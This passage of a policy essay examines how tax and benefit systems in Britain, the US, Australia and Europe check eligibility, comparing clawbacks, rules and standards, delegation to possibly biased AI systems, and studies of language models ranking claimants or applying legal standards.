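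Even a simple calculation from the government's own records can go wrong. Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), needs to know how much State Pension each taxpayer received. The pension rises every April, and HMRC's rule is to count one week at the old rate and 51 at the new one. Flanagan explains in *Are you paying the right amount of tax on your state pension?* that a systems change in 2010 made HMRC's software count all 52 weeks at the new rate. HMRC then put the wrong figure on pre-filled tax returns and used it in other tax calculations.

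For 2025–26 the mistake added £9.05 to the taxable income of someone on the full new pension, which costs a 20% taxpayer about £1.81. Few pensioners would notice that, and the fault took about 15 years to become public. IBTimes UK's *1.7 Million State Pensioners Affected By HMRC Error* (2026) credits the accountancy firm Grant Thornton with spotting it. The government first told Parliament that the error affected a "sub-set" of pensioners, who could telephone to correct their figures. By September 2026, HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), estimated that about 3.2 million people would get repayments totalling £19.3 million. They will not have to claim, but HMRC's data are reliable only from 2020–21, so it will correct earlier years only for people who ask and have evidence.

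Pre-filling the figure saved pensioners from working it out themselves, and the average loss was only about £6. But it also removed a check, because people are less likely to question a number the tax office has supplied. The rule and the data were simple, and an inspector could have found the mistake by recalculating one pensioner's income from HMRC's published guidance.

### American tax credits

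The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supplements the earnings of low-paid American workers, requires the tax office to check facts that nobody reports to it. The credit rises with earnings, levels off and then shrinks, and it is much larger for people with children. A qualifying child generally has to live with the claimant for more than half the year.

The IRS can check wages against employers' reports, but it has no register of where children live. In recent years it has estimated that about a quarter to a third of EITC money is paid improperly. The law sets a goal of less than 10%, and the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, TIGTA (2024), found that the IRS still missed that goal in fiscal year 2023. Some improper payments are honest mistakes, as when two separated parents each believe they can claim the same child. The IRS handles wages very accurately, so its high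 error rate on the EITC is strong evidence that putting a benefit in the tax system does not by itself make it easy to check.

Much of the work also falls on claimants. Santens puts the average cost of preparing the tax return at 11% of the credit. Scheffler and colleagues report that about 5 million eligible people don't claim the credit, giving up roughly $7 billion a year.

The IRS's checks on the credit have also contributed to a racial disparity in audits. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn and colleagues, 2023) found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. An important cause of the disparity was that the IRS audited Black EITC claimants more often than other EITC claimants.

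The researchers then simulated other ways of choosing whom to audit. If the IRS had chosen the returns with the most underreported tax, it would not have audited Black taxpayers more often. The disparity grew when the simulated agency looked for wrongly claimed credits instead of all unpaid tax, tried to avoid audits that found nothing, or limited the number of complicated EITC returns it selected.

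The last of these fits Bullock and colleagues' argument that EITC claimants attract audits because their returns are simple to process. A return with business income takes an examiner much longer, so an agency that wants many audits for little money will tend to avoid such returns, even when the taxpayer owes more. Making one group easier to check can increase scrutiny of that group without improving oversight of the whole system.

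The expanded Child Tax Credit of 2021 was much closer to a universal payment. Congress raised it from $2,000 to $3,000 a child, or $3,600 for children under six, and reduced the increase only for single people with incomes above $75,000 and married couples with incomes above $150,000. From July to December, the IRS paid half the estimated credit in monthly instalments, based on families' 2020 returns, or their 2019 returns if it had nothing newer.

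TIGTA's *American Rescue Plan Act* (2022) checked 178.9 million of these payments and found that 98% went to eligible people. The other 3.3 million, worth $1.1 billion or about 1.4% of the money, went to people who did not qualify, for example because the child was too old or another taxpayer had claimed the same child. But the IRS failed to make 8.3 million payments, worth $3.7 billion, to 4.1 million eligible taxpayers, which was about 4.5% of the payments that should have gone out. The 98% figure leaves out this larger error because it covers only payments the IRS made.

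Some of the causes had nothing to do with income. One programming error excluded people who file taxes without a Social Security number. Another stopped payments when only one spouse had updated the couple's bank details. The IRS also imported some bank account numbers without their final digits, so 123450000 would become 123450. TIGTA reported the first errors while the programme was running, and the IRS sent more than 1.9 million catch-up payments in August and September. A universal payment could have the same bank errors, which would be just as easy to find.

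The 98% and the EITC's error rate come from different kinds of checks, so they are not directly comparable. TIGTA compared payments with tax records, which can reveal a child's age or a duplicate claim. The EITC estimates come from audits in which examiners ask for proof of where the child lived. A similar audit of the 2021 payments would probably have found more errors. Still, the 2021 programme had fewer errors to find than the EITC, because small changes in most families' earnings did not affect their payments.

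Families also had to compare the advance payments they had received with the credit they were due the next year. A later audit found 3.8 million returns on which the taxpayer's figure differed from the IRS's, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Miscalculated Thousands of Child Tax Credits, TIGTA Says*. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) believed about $1 billion in advances was still outstanding. The IRS refused to pursue people who had not filed a return.

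### Clawing back Child Benefit

Britain pays Child Benefit to families who claim it, whatever their income. Since January 2013 it has recovered the benefit from better-off families through the High Income Child Benefit Charge. The higher earner in a couple repays 1% of the benefit for each £200 of income above £60,000, and all of it once their income reaches £80,000.

LITRG's *High income child benefit charge* gives the example of Chris and Paul, who have three children. Chris earns £22,000 and receives £3,148.60 in Child Benefit. Paul earns £65,000, so he has to repay 25% of the benefit, or £787, although none of the money went to him. A couple with a single income of £60,200 pays some of the charge, while a couple in which each partner earns £60,199 pays nothing.

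The charge again depends on whether two people live together as a couple, which is one of the hardest facts to check. It also relies on information that the person who owes the tax may not have. Paul has to know that Chris claims the benefit, and both need to know which of them earns more.

Until October 2025, someone in Paul's position had to file a tax return to pay the charge, even if his employer deducted all his other tax. Many people didn't know this, and HMRC fined them for failing to tell it about the charge. *High Income Child Benefit Charge penalty for failure to notify chargeability* includes remarks by a judge who was uncomfortable that HMRC was penalising a man for not reporting a payment that another part of HMRC had made. After years of criticism, these penalties fell from 7,007 in 2022–23 to 75 the next year, according to Quilter's *High Income Child Benefit Charge penalties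 collapse by 99%* (2025).

HMRC even had trouble establishing that it could collect the charge. LITRG's *HMRC told high income child benefit charge assessments not valid* explains that, in a case brought by a taxpayer named Wilkes, a tribunal found that HMRC had no legal mechanism for assessing someone who had not filed a return. HMRC also lost in the Court of Appeal, and Parliament changed the law retrospectively. Collyer Bristow's *Upper Tribunal to hear joined appeals* (2026), a notice from lawyers for some of the taxpayers, shows that people were still disputing the effect of that change in July 2026.

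Employees can now ask HMRC to collect the charge from their wages. Only 8,840 people used the new service in 2025–26. Quilter's *Just 7% of eligible families have switched from Self Assessment* (2026) compares that figure with the 126,000 people who seemed suitable for it in 2022–23. The charge started at a lower income in 2022–23, so the true share is probably somewhat higher than 7%. People who file Self Assessment returns must take themselves out of Self Assessment before they can switch. Since July 2026, HMRC has pre-filled the Child Benefit figures on about 300,000 online returns. It runs both the benefit and the tax, so it could in principle have done this much earlier.

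Some families avoid the charge by not claiming. HMRC's *Child Benefit Statistics* (2026) reports that the share of eligible children whose families claim fell from 97% in 2012 to 87% in 2025, and gives the charge as the likely main reason. Another 685,000 families claim but choose not to receive the money. Claiming without payment is safer than not claiming, because a parent who claims for a child under 12 also gets credits towards the State Pension. A parent at home who doesn't claim can lose years of these credits without realising it. HMRC plans to let people claim replacement credits from April 2027, which will mean checking who was caring for a child years earlier. Such gaps can take decades to come to light, as they did for carers who are now retired.

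### Clawing back the Winter Fuel Payment

The newer charge on the Winter Fuel Payment avoids several of these problems. In 2024 the government restricted this heating payment to pensioners on means-tested benefits. In 2025 it restored the payment to all pensioners, but it now takes the money back from those whose own taxable income is above £35,000. HMRC expected almost two million people to repay the first year's money (*Pensioners urged to be alert to Winter Fuel Payment scams*, 2026).

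DWP makes the payments and sends HMRC the details, except for people who were on one of five means-tested benefits in a particular week of September. HMRC's *PAYE14020* describes how HMRC then recovers the money. If the pensioner does not file a tax return, HMRC changes the code that tells an employer or pension provider how much tax to deduct. To recover £200 from someone who pays tax at 20%, it reduces the person's tax-free income by £1,000. This collects about £17 a month, and the pensioner usually doesn't have to do anything. People who file a return must make sure it includes the charge.

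This works better largely because the government fitted the rule to the tax records it already had. A partner's income doesn't matter, and HMRC recovers either the whole payment or none of it. Lord Birt questioned the efficiency of a letter that promises a pensioner £200 and warns that HMRC may take it all back. In a written answer, UK Parliament's *Winter Fuel Payment* (2026), the minister Baroness Sherlock argued that testing incomes before paying would delay the money and require major changes to DWP's systems.

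The strict limit makes small errors more important. Suppose a pensioner's true income is £34,995. The extra £9.05 that HMRC's software was adding to State Pension income would put them over £35,000 and cost them the whole £200, unless somebody corrected it. Reducing the payment gradually would prevent such a large loss from a small error, but more people would need an exact calculation.

The timing is awkward too. Pensioners had to refuse the 2026 payment by 20 September, more than six months before the end of the tax year that determines whether they can keep it. HMRC is also moving from collecting the money afterwards to collecting it in the same tax year. During the change, some people will repay two winters' money at once, at about £33 a month, according to LITRG's *Winter fuel payment charge*. From April 2027, some will begin repaying the next winter's payment months before they receive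 it. They may reasonably think HMRC has made a mistake, and each enquiry takes staff time. Criminals have also exploited the confusion, and HMRC received more than 25,000 reports of related scams in a year.

### Whether the work shrinks or moves

Clawbacks reduce the number of income checks a benefit needs. In 2024–25, about 310,000 people owed the Child Benefit charge, while roughly 6.9 million families received the benefit. Most families never had to show anyone their income to get or keep it. Universal Credit, by contrast, requires an income figure for every household every month. The tax office already has to establish most of the relevant incomes, so reusing them adds little work.

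The remaining work moves to the tax office, and to families when the tax office lacks information or has not linked its own records. The Winter Fuel charge requires less work from people than the Child Benefit charge because it uses one person's income and HMRC receives the payment data automatically. Almost all of the difficulty remains in the EITC because the IRS still has to find out who lives with whom.

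A government could reduce the work further by not clawing the payment back. In the example at the start of this section, the extra 20% tax applies to everyone with an income, whether or not they took the payment. The tax office doesn't have to know who took it, so it needs no link to the payment records, no system for opting out and no rule about which partner repays. Nobody can avoid the tax by refusing the money, so better-off parents would have no reason to stop claiming. The tax office would still have to find undeclared business income, and a higher tax rate would give people more reason to hide it.

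## Decisions that need judgement

Even if the tax office takes over the income test, somebody still has to use judgement to answer questions such as how much help a disabled person needs with washing and dressing, or whether a family's emergency justifies a grant. A government can reduce this work by replacing such a question with one whose answer a clerk can look up, or by limiting the range of possible answers.

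### Rules and standards

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of two ways of writing law. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, while officials or judges settle the content of a standard afterwards. "Pay £200 to anyone whose boiler has broken and who has less than £500 in savings" is a rule, and "Pay a grant where hardship justifies it" is a standard. Rules take more work to write, because somebody has to find out in advance which emergencies matter and how much they cost. Standards take more work to apply, because an official has to work this out again in every case, and claimants find the result harder to predict.

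The better choice therefore depends largely on how often the law will apply. Suppose a hardship standard takes 100 hours to draft and three hours to apply to each case, while a rule takes 5,100 hours to draft and half an hour to apply. The rule saves two and a half hours per case, so it makes up for the 5,000 extra hours of drafting after 2,000 cases. A national benefit would reach that number in days, while a small local fund might take years.

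AI weakens this argument for rules. If a language model summarised the evidence and cut the time for applying the standard to one hour, the rule would save only half an hour per case and would take 10,000 cases to break even. But an official would spend most of that hour checking the model's work, so an office that cut that hour too would give up oversight.

Kaplow treats the choice between rules and standards as separate from the choice between simple and complex law, so replacing a standard with a rule does not by itself make a programme easier to inspect.

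The philosopher Frederick Schauer described the main drawback of rules in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). Every rule rests on a generalisation that is false in some cases, so it covers some cases it shouldn't and misses some it should cover. Suppose a pension starts at 67 because people of that age often can't work. A healthy 67-year-old consultant who plans to keep working will get it, but a 63-year-old builder who can't work because of a bad back won't. If officials could depart from the age limit whenever its purpose seemed to require it, they would be basing decisions on the purpose, and the limit would have little effect.

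Schauer thought accepting these bad results could still be sensible, because people who are free to follow a law's purpose also make mistakes. An age limit might give the wrong result in 6% of cases and officials with complete freedom in only 4%, but an inspector would have trouble finding the officials' mistakes. The people the age limit treats badly are easy to identify, and a legislature can debate what to do about them.

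### How much freedom to allow

Economists study a similar choice, which they call delegation. Someone in charge has to rely on an agent who knows more about each case but has slightly different aims. The person in charge can't check each answer, but can restrict which answers the agent may give.

Suppose an agent sets monthly care awards between £0 and £1,000, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the right award is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. The agent can see the right award but prefers to pay b more. If b is 0.1, it prefers to pay £100 too much. The loss from a wrong award is the square of the error, so one large error counts for more than several small ones that add up to the same amount.

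If the office pays everyone 0.5, the expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If it gives the agent complete freedom, every award is too high by b and the loss is b², or 0.01 when b is 0.1. The office can do slightly better by capping awards at 1 − b, which is 0.9 here. The agent then pays 0.9 to everyone whose right award is above 0.8. The average right award in that group is also 0.9, so the cap is correct on average for the people it affects. The expected loss is b² − 4b³/3, or about 0.009.

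| Bias b | Best cap | Loss with the cap | Loss with complete freedom | Loss with a fixed answer of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

A loss of 0.009 corresponds to a typical error of about £93, and a loss of 0.083 to about £289. At a bias of 0.5, the cap is also 0.5. Without the cap, the agent would always pay at least that much, so the cap gives everyone the same award, as a fixed answer would.

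When the bias is small and known, this theory counts against fixed rules. An agent who overpays by £100 still uses a lot of information about each person that a flat award doesn't use. But the calculation leaves out the cost of oversight. It also assumes that the agent's only fault is a steady bias, with no carelessness or misreading.

The best restriction also depends on the cases. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example in which only two answers are ever right. With the numbers adjusted to the scale used here, the right award is either 0.4 or 0.9, and the agent prefers to pay 0.1 more. If the office permits only those two amounts, the agent chooses 0.4 for the lower group, because 0.9 is far above the 0.5 it would like to pay. Every award is then correct, which no cap could achieve. A benefit with a few widely spaced rates can control a small bias in this way. PIP, for example, pays either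 a standard or an enhanced rate for each of its two components. However, with so few rates, people whose needs fall between them get the wrong amount.

### When nobody knows the bias

An office that buys an AI system may not know how the system is biased. The training data may come from years when officials were unusually strict, and the supplier may replace the underlying model without warning, as apparently happened with the system that Simpson and colleagues tested.

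Suppose tests suggest that the system overpays by 0.1, so the office caps awards at 0.9, but the system actually overpays by 0.5. The expected loss is then 0.142. This is well above the loss from paying everyone the same amount, which is 0.083 whatever the system's bias, because the system doesn't affect those payments. If the system instead underpays by 0.5, the loss is 0.167, because a cap doesn't raise awards that are too low. With a cap of 0.9, paying everyone the same amount becomes the better choice once the system overpays by more than about 0.35.

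Uncertainty about a system's bias raises the expected loss even when the office's best guess is right on average, because losses grow with the square of the bias. A system with complete freedom and a known bias of 0.2 has a loss of 0.04. If its bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, the average bias is the same but the expected loss is 0.08.

*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers an office that knows nothing about how often different needs arise and judges each policy by its worst case. If the office has to publish one list of permitted awards, it should permit any award when the bias is at most 0.5 and only one fixed award when the bias is larger. No intermediate list does better, because any list that lets awards respond to need exposes the office to the full bias in some case.

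The office can do better if it is allowed to randomly vary which awards the agent may make. For a bias of 0.5, the best policy found by He and colleagues always permits a default award of about 0.41 and never permits anything between that and about 0.59. It sometimes also permits a range of awards above 0.59, with limits drawn at random. This reduces the worst-case loss from 0.25 to about 0.167. The same policy is still best when the office knows only an upper limit on the bias, so the office has to plan for the largest bias it can't rule out.

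A benefit office would struggle to defend a lottery to claimants, but it could offer a standard award and a much higher exceptional one, with nothing in between. An agent could not then add a little to every payment, and anyone who wanted to help a person in unusual need would have to depart from the standard award by a large and visible amount.

These results support fixed rules when an office has serious doubts about a system. Half the possible range is a very large bias, and smaller doubts are a better reason for caps and widely spaced rates than for fixed rules. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) makes a related argument about AI in general. Handing over every kind of decision requires a system whose values are almost exactly right, but handing over particular kinds can make sense with a moderate mismatch if the system is accurate enough or can do things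 that people can't.

An office can also measure an AI system's bias more easily than a caseworker's. It can run the system on 1,000 past cases overnight and compare the awards with careful human decisions. If individual differences are typically about 0.2, the comparison would measure the average bias to within about 0.012. The measurement is only as accurate as the human decisions, and the office has to repeat it whenever the model changes.

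### Experiments on AI and human judgement

*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi et al., 2025) tested whether language models could rank homeless people by need, using real assessments from St. Louis. The records covered 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. To keep them confidential, the researchers used two small models that they could run on their own machines. Each model read two households' questionnaire answers at a time and chose which household should get the more intensive housing help. An algorithm then combined these choices into a full ranking. The models compared about 40% of the possible pairs, or roughly 21,000 pairs for the single adults.

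Researchers ran each model twice and compared the two rankings. The correlations ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, so someone near the top of one list could easily be in the middle of the next. The models' rankings also had almost no relationship to the official vulnerability scores, but those scores are an imperfect measure, since they barely predicted which families and young people got intensive help.

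In another test, eight models, most of them larger, chose between the two households in each of ten invented pairs. When they saw only forecasts of each household's risk of becoming homeless again, seven of the eight tended to favour the household with the lower risk. The eighth, GPT-3.5, nearly always favoured the one with the higher risk. St. Louis is supposed to give priority to the most vulnerable, so it could have changed its policy without realising it by buying one of the other seven.

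All of these models are now old, and newer ones can be far more consistent. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that 61 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A driver had injured a passenger, and the judge had to choose between the law of Kansas, which limited compensation for pain and similar harm to $250,000, and the law of Nebraska, which had no limit. In some versions, a rule required the judge to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. In others, the judge had to follow a standard and pick whichever state had the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which the experimenters took to be the one where both people lived.

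GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, while the judges gave it 52% of the time. Varying how sympathetic the driver and the passenger seemed had no clear effect on either GPT-5 or the judges. This is good evidence that a modern model can apply a standard consistently when it has the relevant law and a clear set of facts. The facts of a benefit claim are often less clear. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) reports that language models alone did not reproduce how child welfare caseworkers decide, which involves repeated discussion with colleagues and supervisors.

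Human judgement also varies for reasons unrelated to the claimant. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) examined housing placements that St. Louis caseworkers made without AI between 2008 and 2014. The researchers trained a short decision tree to predict the usual placement for each household, and counted any departure from the prediction as a use of discretion. The odds of a departure were 24% higher on Mondays than on other weekdays. When the tree predicted transitional housing, the odds that caseworkers chose a basic shelter instead were about 5% lower for each household that had left transitional housing in the previous week.

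In their mathematical model, a sensible caseworker might act like this because exceptions are limited. Suppose a caseworker can make one exception in two days. Tomorrow's case is equally likely to be one where an exception achieves nothing and one where it does 8 units of good. Saving the exception is worth 4 units on average, so the caseworker should use it today only if it would do more good than that. If rare cases would benefit enormously, the caseworker should wait longer. When there are free places, making an exception sacrifices less future good, so caseworkers should make more of them.

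The Monday effect may have other causes, such as more difficult cases building up over the weekend. Either way, a reviewer who compared two similar files without knowing how many beds were free might see unequal treatment where the caseworker had acted reasonably.

### Telling a wrong judgement from a reasonable one

The judges' low score in the accident case may partly reflect how the experimenters defined an error. Posner and Saran point out that the "most significant relationship" standard lists several factors, including where the injury happened. A judge who gave that factor more weight may have used the freedom the standard allows. The judges also seemed reluctant to limit an injured passenger's compensation. Only 31% applied Kansas law, although it was the expected answer in 46% of their cases. People would disagree about whether this was lawless or just. GPT-5's perfect score likewise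 measures agreement with the experimenters' reading of the standard.

A reviewer who disagrees with one decision has weak evidence of a mistake. PIP tribunals often reverse decisions that reviewers within the department might have passed. Disagreement across many cases is much stronger evidence. Suppose experienced assessors, working independently, would refuse about 20% of a certain type of claim. If an AI system refuses 45 out of 100 such claims, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the system is probably stricter than the assessors. Producing a reliable benchmark for this comparison would take 500 hours if five assessors each spent an hour on each of the 100 claims.

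Testers of tax software compare cases that differ in one fact, and the same method works for judgements. A care award should change if the claimant loses the use of a hand, but not if only the claimant's name is different. The tests need to include facts that ought to matter, as GPT-4.1's results show. In the accident case, it always chose the law of the state where the two people lived, which was right every time under the standard and wrong every time under the rule. A reviewer who had tested it only under the standard would have found no errors.

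Some faults show up even when nobody knows the right answer. If a model puts Ann ahead of Ben, Ben ahead of Cara and Cara ahead of Ann, no ranking can fit all three choices. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) calculates a consistency score from the share of groups of three that form such a circle. When many people are ranked, the score is about one minus four times that share. A model that chose at random would produce circles in about a quarter of these groups and score about 0. If one group in ten formed a circle, the score would be about 0.6. The researchers could estimate the score from 435 comparisons among a sample of 30 people.

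They also recommend checking whether two separate runs give the same ranking, because a model can do well on one test and badly on the other. Of three small models they tested, Llama had the fewest circles in all four sets of cases, while Qwen had the most stable rankings between runs. Neither test would catch a model with a perfectly consistent bias, such as always putting people with children last.

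Reviewers can check an official's reasons as well as the result. Courts in many countries ask whether the official considered the relevant facts, ignored irrelevant ones and treated the choice as open. English law also forbids an official with discretion from following a policy so rigidly that no exception is possible. Software can break this principle by treating every case the same way, as when Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework kept cancelling payments after the law had made cancellation a matter of judgement. Reviewing reasons works less well for a language model, because its written reasons can be unreliable.

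### Legal limits on automating judgement

German law distinguishes between applying rules and exercising judgement, much as the claim about simple rules does. Since 2017, section 35a of the federal Administrative Procedure Act has let a computer take a decision without an official only if another law permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion is the freedom to choose what to do once the facts are settled, while a margin of assessment is the freedom to judge whether the facts meet a vague condition. The general German rule would therefore exclude some decisions that resemble a PIP assessment from full automation, even if the result followed automatically from the points.

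Germany has separate, looser provisions for social benefits and taxes, which let a computer decide unless there is a reason for an official to deal with the individual case. The programmes with the most decisions therefore have the less precise limit, and somebody has to write the criteria for sending a case to an official.

Estonia has authorised automated decisions agency by agency. Its tax authority and unemployment insurance fund can issue decisions without an official taking part. The general law on administrative procedure still requires anyone using discretion to consider the relevant facts and people's legitimate interests, so full automation fits best for decisions that involve no discretion.

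Under general rules Finland adopted in 2023, a computer can decide a matter if nothing in it needs case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. For example, an official could decide whether a claimant had a good reason for applying late, and software could then calculate the payment. The software has to follow rules that people wrote in advance, so a learned model can't make the final decision. The person affected must generally be able to ask the authority for a free review of the decision. Of the three countries' approaches, Finland's is the most useful to an inspector because it separates the judgement from the calculation and leaves a record of each.

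The European Union's AI Act defines AI partly by its ability to infer how to produce a result from the data it receives, and the Act's introductory text excludes systems that only carry out rules defined by people. A learned model that assesses eligibility for public assistance is generally high-risk under the Act. Its supplier must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep technical documents and design the system so that people can supervise it. A public body must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using it. These duties usually don't cover a conventional program that applies written benefit rules, although the boundary is unclear for expert systems that draw their own inferences from rules and facts.

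These duties were due to start in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them to December 2027. The Act as first passed also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make some older systems comply. Benefit offices will therefore use learned models without the Act's main protections for about another year, and in some cases longer.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. It applies whether the program follows three written rules or uses a learned model. A government can authorise such decisions by law if it provides suitable safeguards. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a benefit office might not escape Article 22 by having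 an official approve whatever a fraud score recommends.

A government that replaces a learned model with written rules can therefore avoid most of the AI Act's duties, but Article 22 of the GDPR still applies. This is reasonable insofar as people can read the rules and recompute the results. But Colorado's faulty benefits system of 2004 also used written rules, and a similar system would probably fall outside the AI Act's high-risk duties today.

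### Standardised disability budgets in Australia

Australia is trying to reduce judgement in a programme where people's needs differ widely. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for more than 700,000 people and costs over A$40 billion a year. Traditionally, a planner has decided which supports, such as hours of personal care, therapy or equipment, are "reasonable and necessary" for each person. Participants often submit reports from therapists and doctors, which can cost them a lot.

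An independent review in 2023 criticised the planning process as inconsistent and stressful. A 2024 law provides for a different kind of plan, with an overall budget based on an assessment of the person's support needs. In 2025 the agency that runs the scheme chose an assessment tool called I-CAN, which a trained assessor completes in a long interview, and planned to start using it in mid-2026. The government argued that people with similar needs would get similar budgets, pay for fewer reports and have more freedom over how to spend the money. It also wanted to slow the growth in the scheme's cost.

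Guardian Australia reported in December 2025 that a computer program would generate the budgets and that staff would have no discretion to change them. It also reported that the tribunal that hears appeals could order a new assessment but could no longer set the funding itself. Disability advocates objected that a standard interview could miss rare, fluctuating or combined conditions, and that people would lose an effective way to correct a bad result. Many remembered a 2021 plan for compulsory independent assessments, which the previous government dropped after strong opposition. Bruce Bonyhady, the scheme's first chair and later co-chair of the 2023 review, had called that plan "robo-planning".

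The government's complaint about inconsistency is serious, because a system that favours people who can afford good reports is unfair as well as hard to inspect. With a formula, an inspector could recompute every budget from the assessor's scores. But the assessor would still use judgement in scoring, and officials would have to decide how much money each level of need requires. If the formula worked badly for only 2% of participants, that would be about 14,000 people.

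Restricting the tribunal could cancel much of the gain in oversight. Appeals are one of the main ways to discover that a formula fails for a particular condition. If the tribunal can only order another assessment, it will be less able to correct problems caused by the formula, because the same scores will produce the same budget. Australia could keep the standard budget but let an official or the tribunal depart from it by a large amount for stated reasons, much like the default and gap in delegation theory.

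### How one vague condition restores the burden

Atkinson's participation income has no means test but requires people to do something useful for society. De Wispelaere and Stirton (2007), in *The Public Administration Case against Participation Income*, tried to write this condition as law and drafted three versions.

The first requires at least ten hours a week of employment, self-employment, charity volunteering, university or college study, or care for a parent, child or spouse. It is clear, but it excludes someone who cares for a neighbour or takes an uncredited training course. It would also cover people who set up charities or enrol on worthless courses to get the money.

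The second version pays anyone "substantially engaged in an appropriate socially valued activity". This matches the purpose much better and is harder to exploit, but two officials could disagree about almost any hobby. The third version refers to a long table of approved jobs, courses, voluntary posts and caring duties. It could be both precise and faithful to the purpose if the table covered every case, but caseworkers and claimants would struggle to understand it. De Wispelaere and Stirton cite studies of American welfare offices in which detailed rules had the opposite of their intended effect, because overloaded staff ignored cumbersome procedures and used their own judgement about what mattered.

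Checking whether people comply is just as difficult. Payroll data can confirm a job and college records can confirm enrolment, but no register shows who cares for a relative at home. An office would have to accept the claimant's word or investigate their family life.

Adding a condition that needs judgement can greatly increase the error rate. In the earlier example, a payment with three easy conditions went wrong in about 6,000 cases in a million. Suppose a government adds a participation condition and the office gets it wrong in 5% of cases. The chance of a correct decision falls to 0.994 × 0.95, or about 94.4%, so almost 56,000 cases in a million are wrong. That is more than nine times as many, even though the payment still has no means test. In many of these cases, the claimant and the office could also disagree about whether the decision was wrong.

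This leaves supporters of a participation income with three options. They can enforce the condition loosely, which makes the payment almost a basic income. They can narrow it to activities that are easy to verify, which makes it more like a conventional work requirement. Or they can enforce a broad condition strictly and accept the burden on staff and claimants. De Wispelaere and Stirton think the compromise is politically unstable because its supporters disagree about which option to choose.

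Language models reduce one of these burdens. A model can search a table of thousands of approved activities and explain the relevant entry to a claimant in seconds, so the third version of the law looks more practical than it did in 2007. But the model can't determine whether someone spent ten hours last week caring for a parent unless the office collects evidence of what happens in that home.

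## Using AI to check complicated programmes

A language model that can search a table of approved activities can also compare a claim with its supporting documents and point out where they disagree. This ability supports the strongest argument against simplifying benefits, which is that governments would not have to drop conditions to save money if AI made checking cheap.

Suppose a condition is worth £10 per claim because it directs money to the right people. If checking it takes £20 of an official's time, the government should drop it. If AI cuts the cost of checking to £2, the condition is worth keeping only if few mistakes get past the check. If 3% of claims still go wrong and each mistake does £200 of harm, the condition costs £8 per claim in total and is still worth having. If 5% go wrong, it costs £12 and isn't. The case for using AI to check complicated programmes therefore depends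 on how many mistakes it misses as well as on how much checking costs.

The law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett took this idea much further in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017). They predicted that lawmakers would state only a general aim and that machines would turn it into a precise instruction for each situation. They called such an instruction a "microdirective". A driver would see a speed limit calculated for that driver, road and weather, instead of being given a fixed limit or a duty to drive reasonably. Lawmakers would no longer have to choose between the certainty of a rule and the flexibility of a standard.

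A hardship fund that worked like this might tell a family that its grant is £183. The family would know the exact amount, but nobody could derive it from the law. An inspector would have to examine the model that produced it, and would still have to check whether the family's income matched the figure the model used. As of late 2026, though, benefit offices mostly use AI to look for mistakes in decisions made under ordinary written rules.

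### Why American states want AI checks

SNAP, the American food assistance programme, is the main test of using AI to check complicated programmes. Its payment error rate is the sum of states' overpayments and underpayments as a share of all benefits issued. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports a national rate of 10.62% for fiscal year 2025 and notes that most of the errors are unintentional.

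The federal government has always paid for SNAP benefits, so states have had little financial reason to reduce errors. ABC News' *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (2026) reports that, under a 2025 law, states will have to pay part of the benefit costs from October 2027: 5% if their error rate is 6–8%, 10% if it is 8–10%, and 15% if it is above 10%. Only nine states were below 6% in 2025. States' share of SNAP's administrative costs also rose from half to three-quarters in October 2026, so each hour of checking now costs them more.

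These thresholds make small improvements very valuable. Missouri had an error rate of 8.7%, and its residents receive about $1.5 billion a year in benefits, so the state could owe $150 million. If its rate were 8.1%, reducing it to 7.9% would prevent $3 million of errors and save the state $75 million. The law also delays the charge for states with rates of at least 13.34%. CBPP's *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance* calls this delay unfair to states that pay more accurately, and warns that some states may cut food assistance or leave the programme.

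### A simulation of AI-assisted review

In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (November 2026), the statistician Alex Chohlas-Wood compared ways for states to catch these errors before they pay. An experienced reviewer rechecks a caseworker's decision. States can't afford to recheck every decision, so they have to choose which ones to review.

The data come from existing audits, in which state auditors take a random sample of households on SNAP every month, re-examine their files, interview them again and collect new information. The public records show which part of each case was wrong and why. Chohlas-Wood trained a risk model on records from fiscal years 2022 and 2023, then used the 2024 records to simulate reviews in 48 states and the District of Columbia. The public records leave out households that turned out to be ineligible, so the simulated error rates generally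 start a few percentage points below the official ones. This probably makes the 6% target look easier to reach than it is.

The first method ranks cases by risk. The model estimates the chance of an error in each case from facts such as the household's size, income, housing costs and the time since its last approval. Reviewers start with the riskiest case and check the same parts of each one, such as wages and other income, without knowing whether it contains an error or what the error is.

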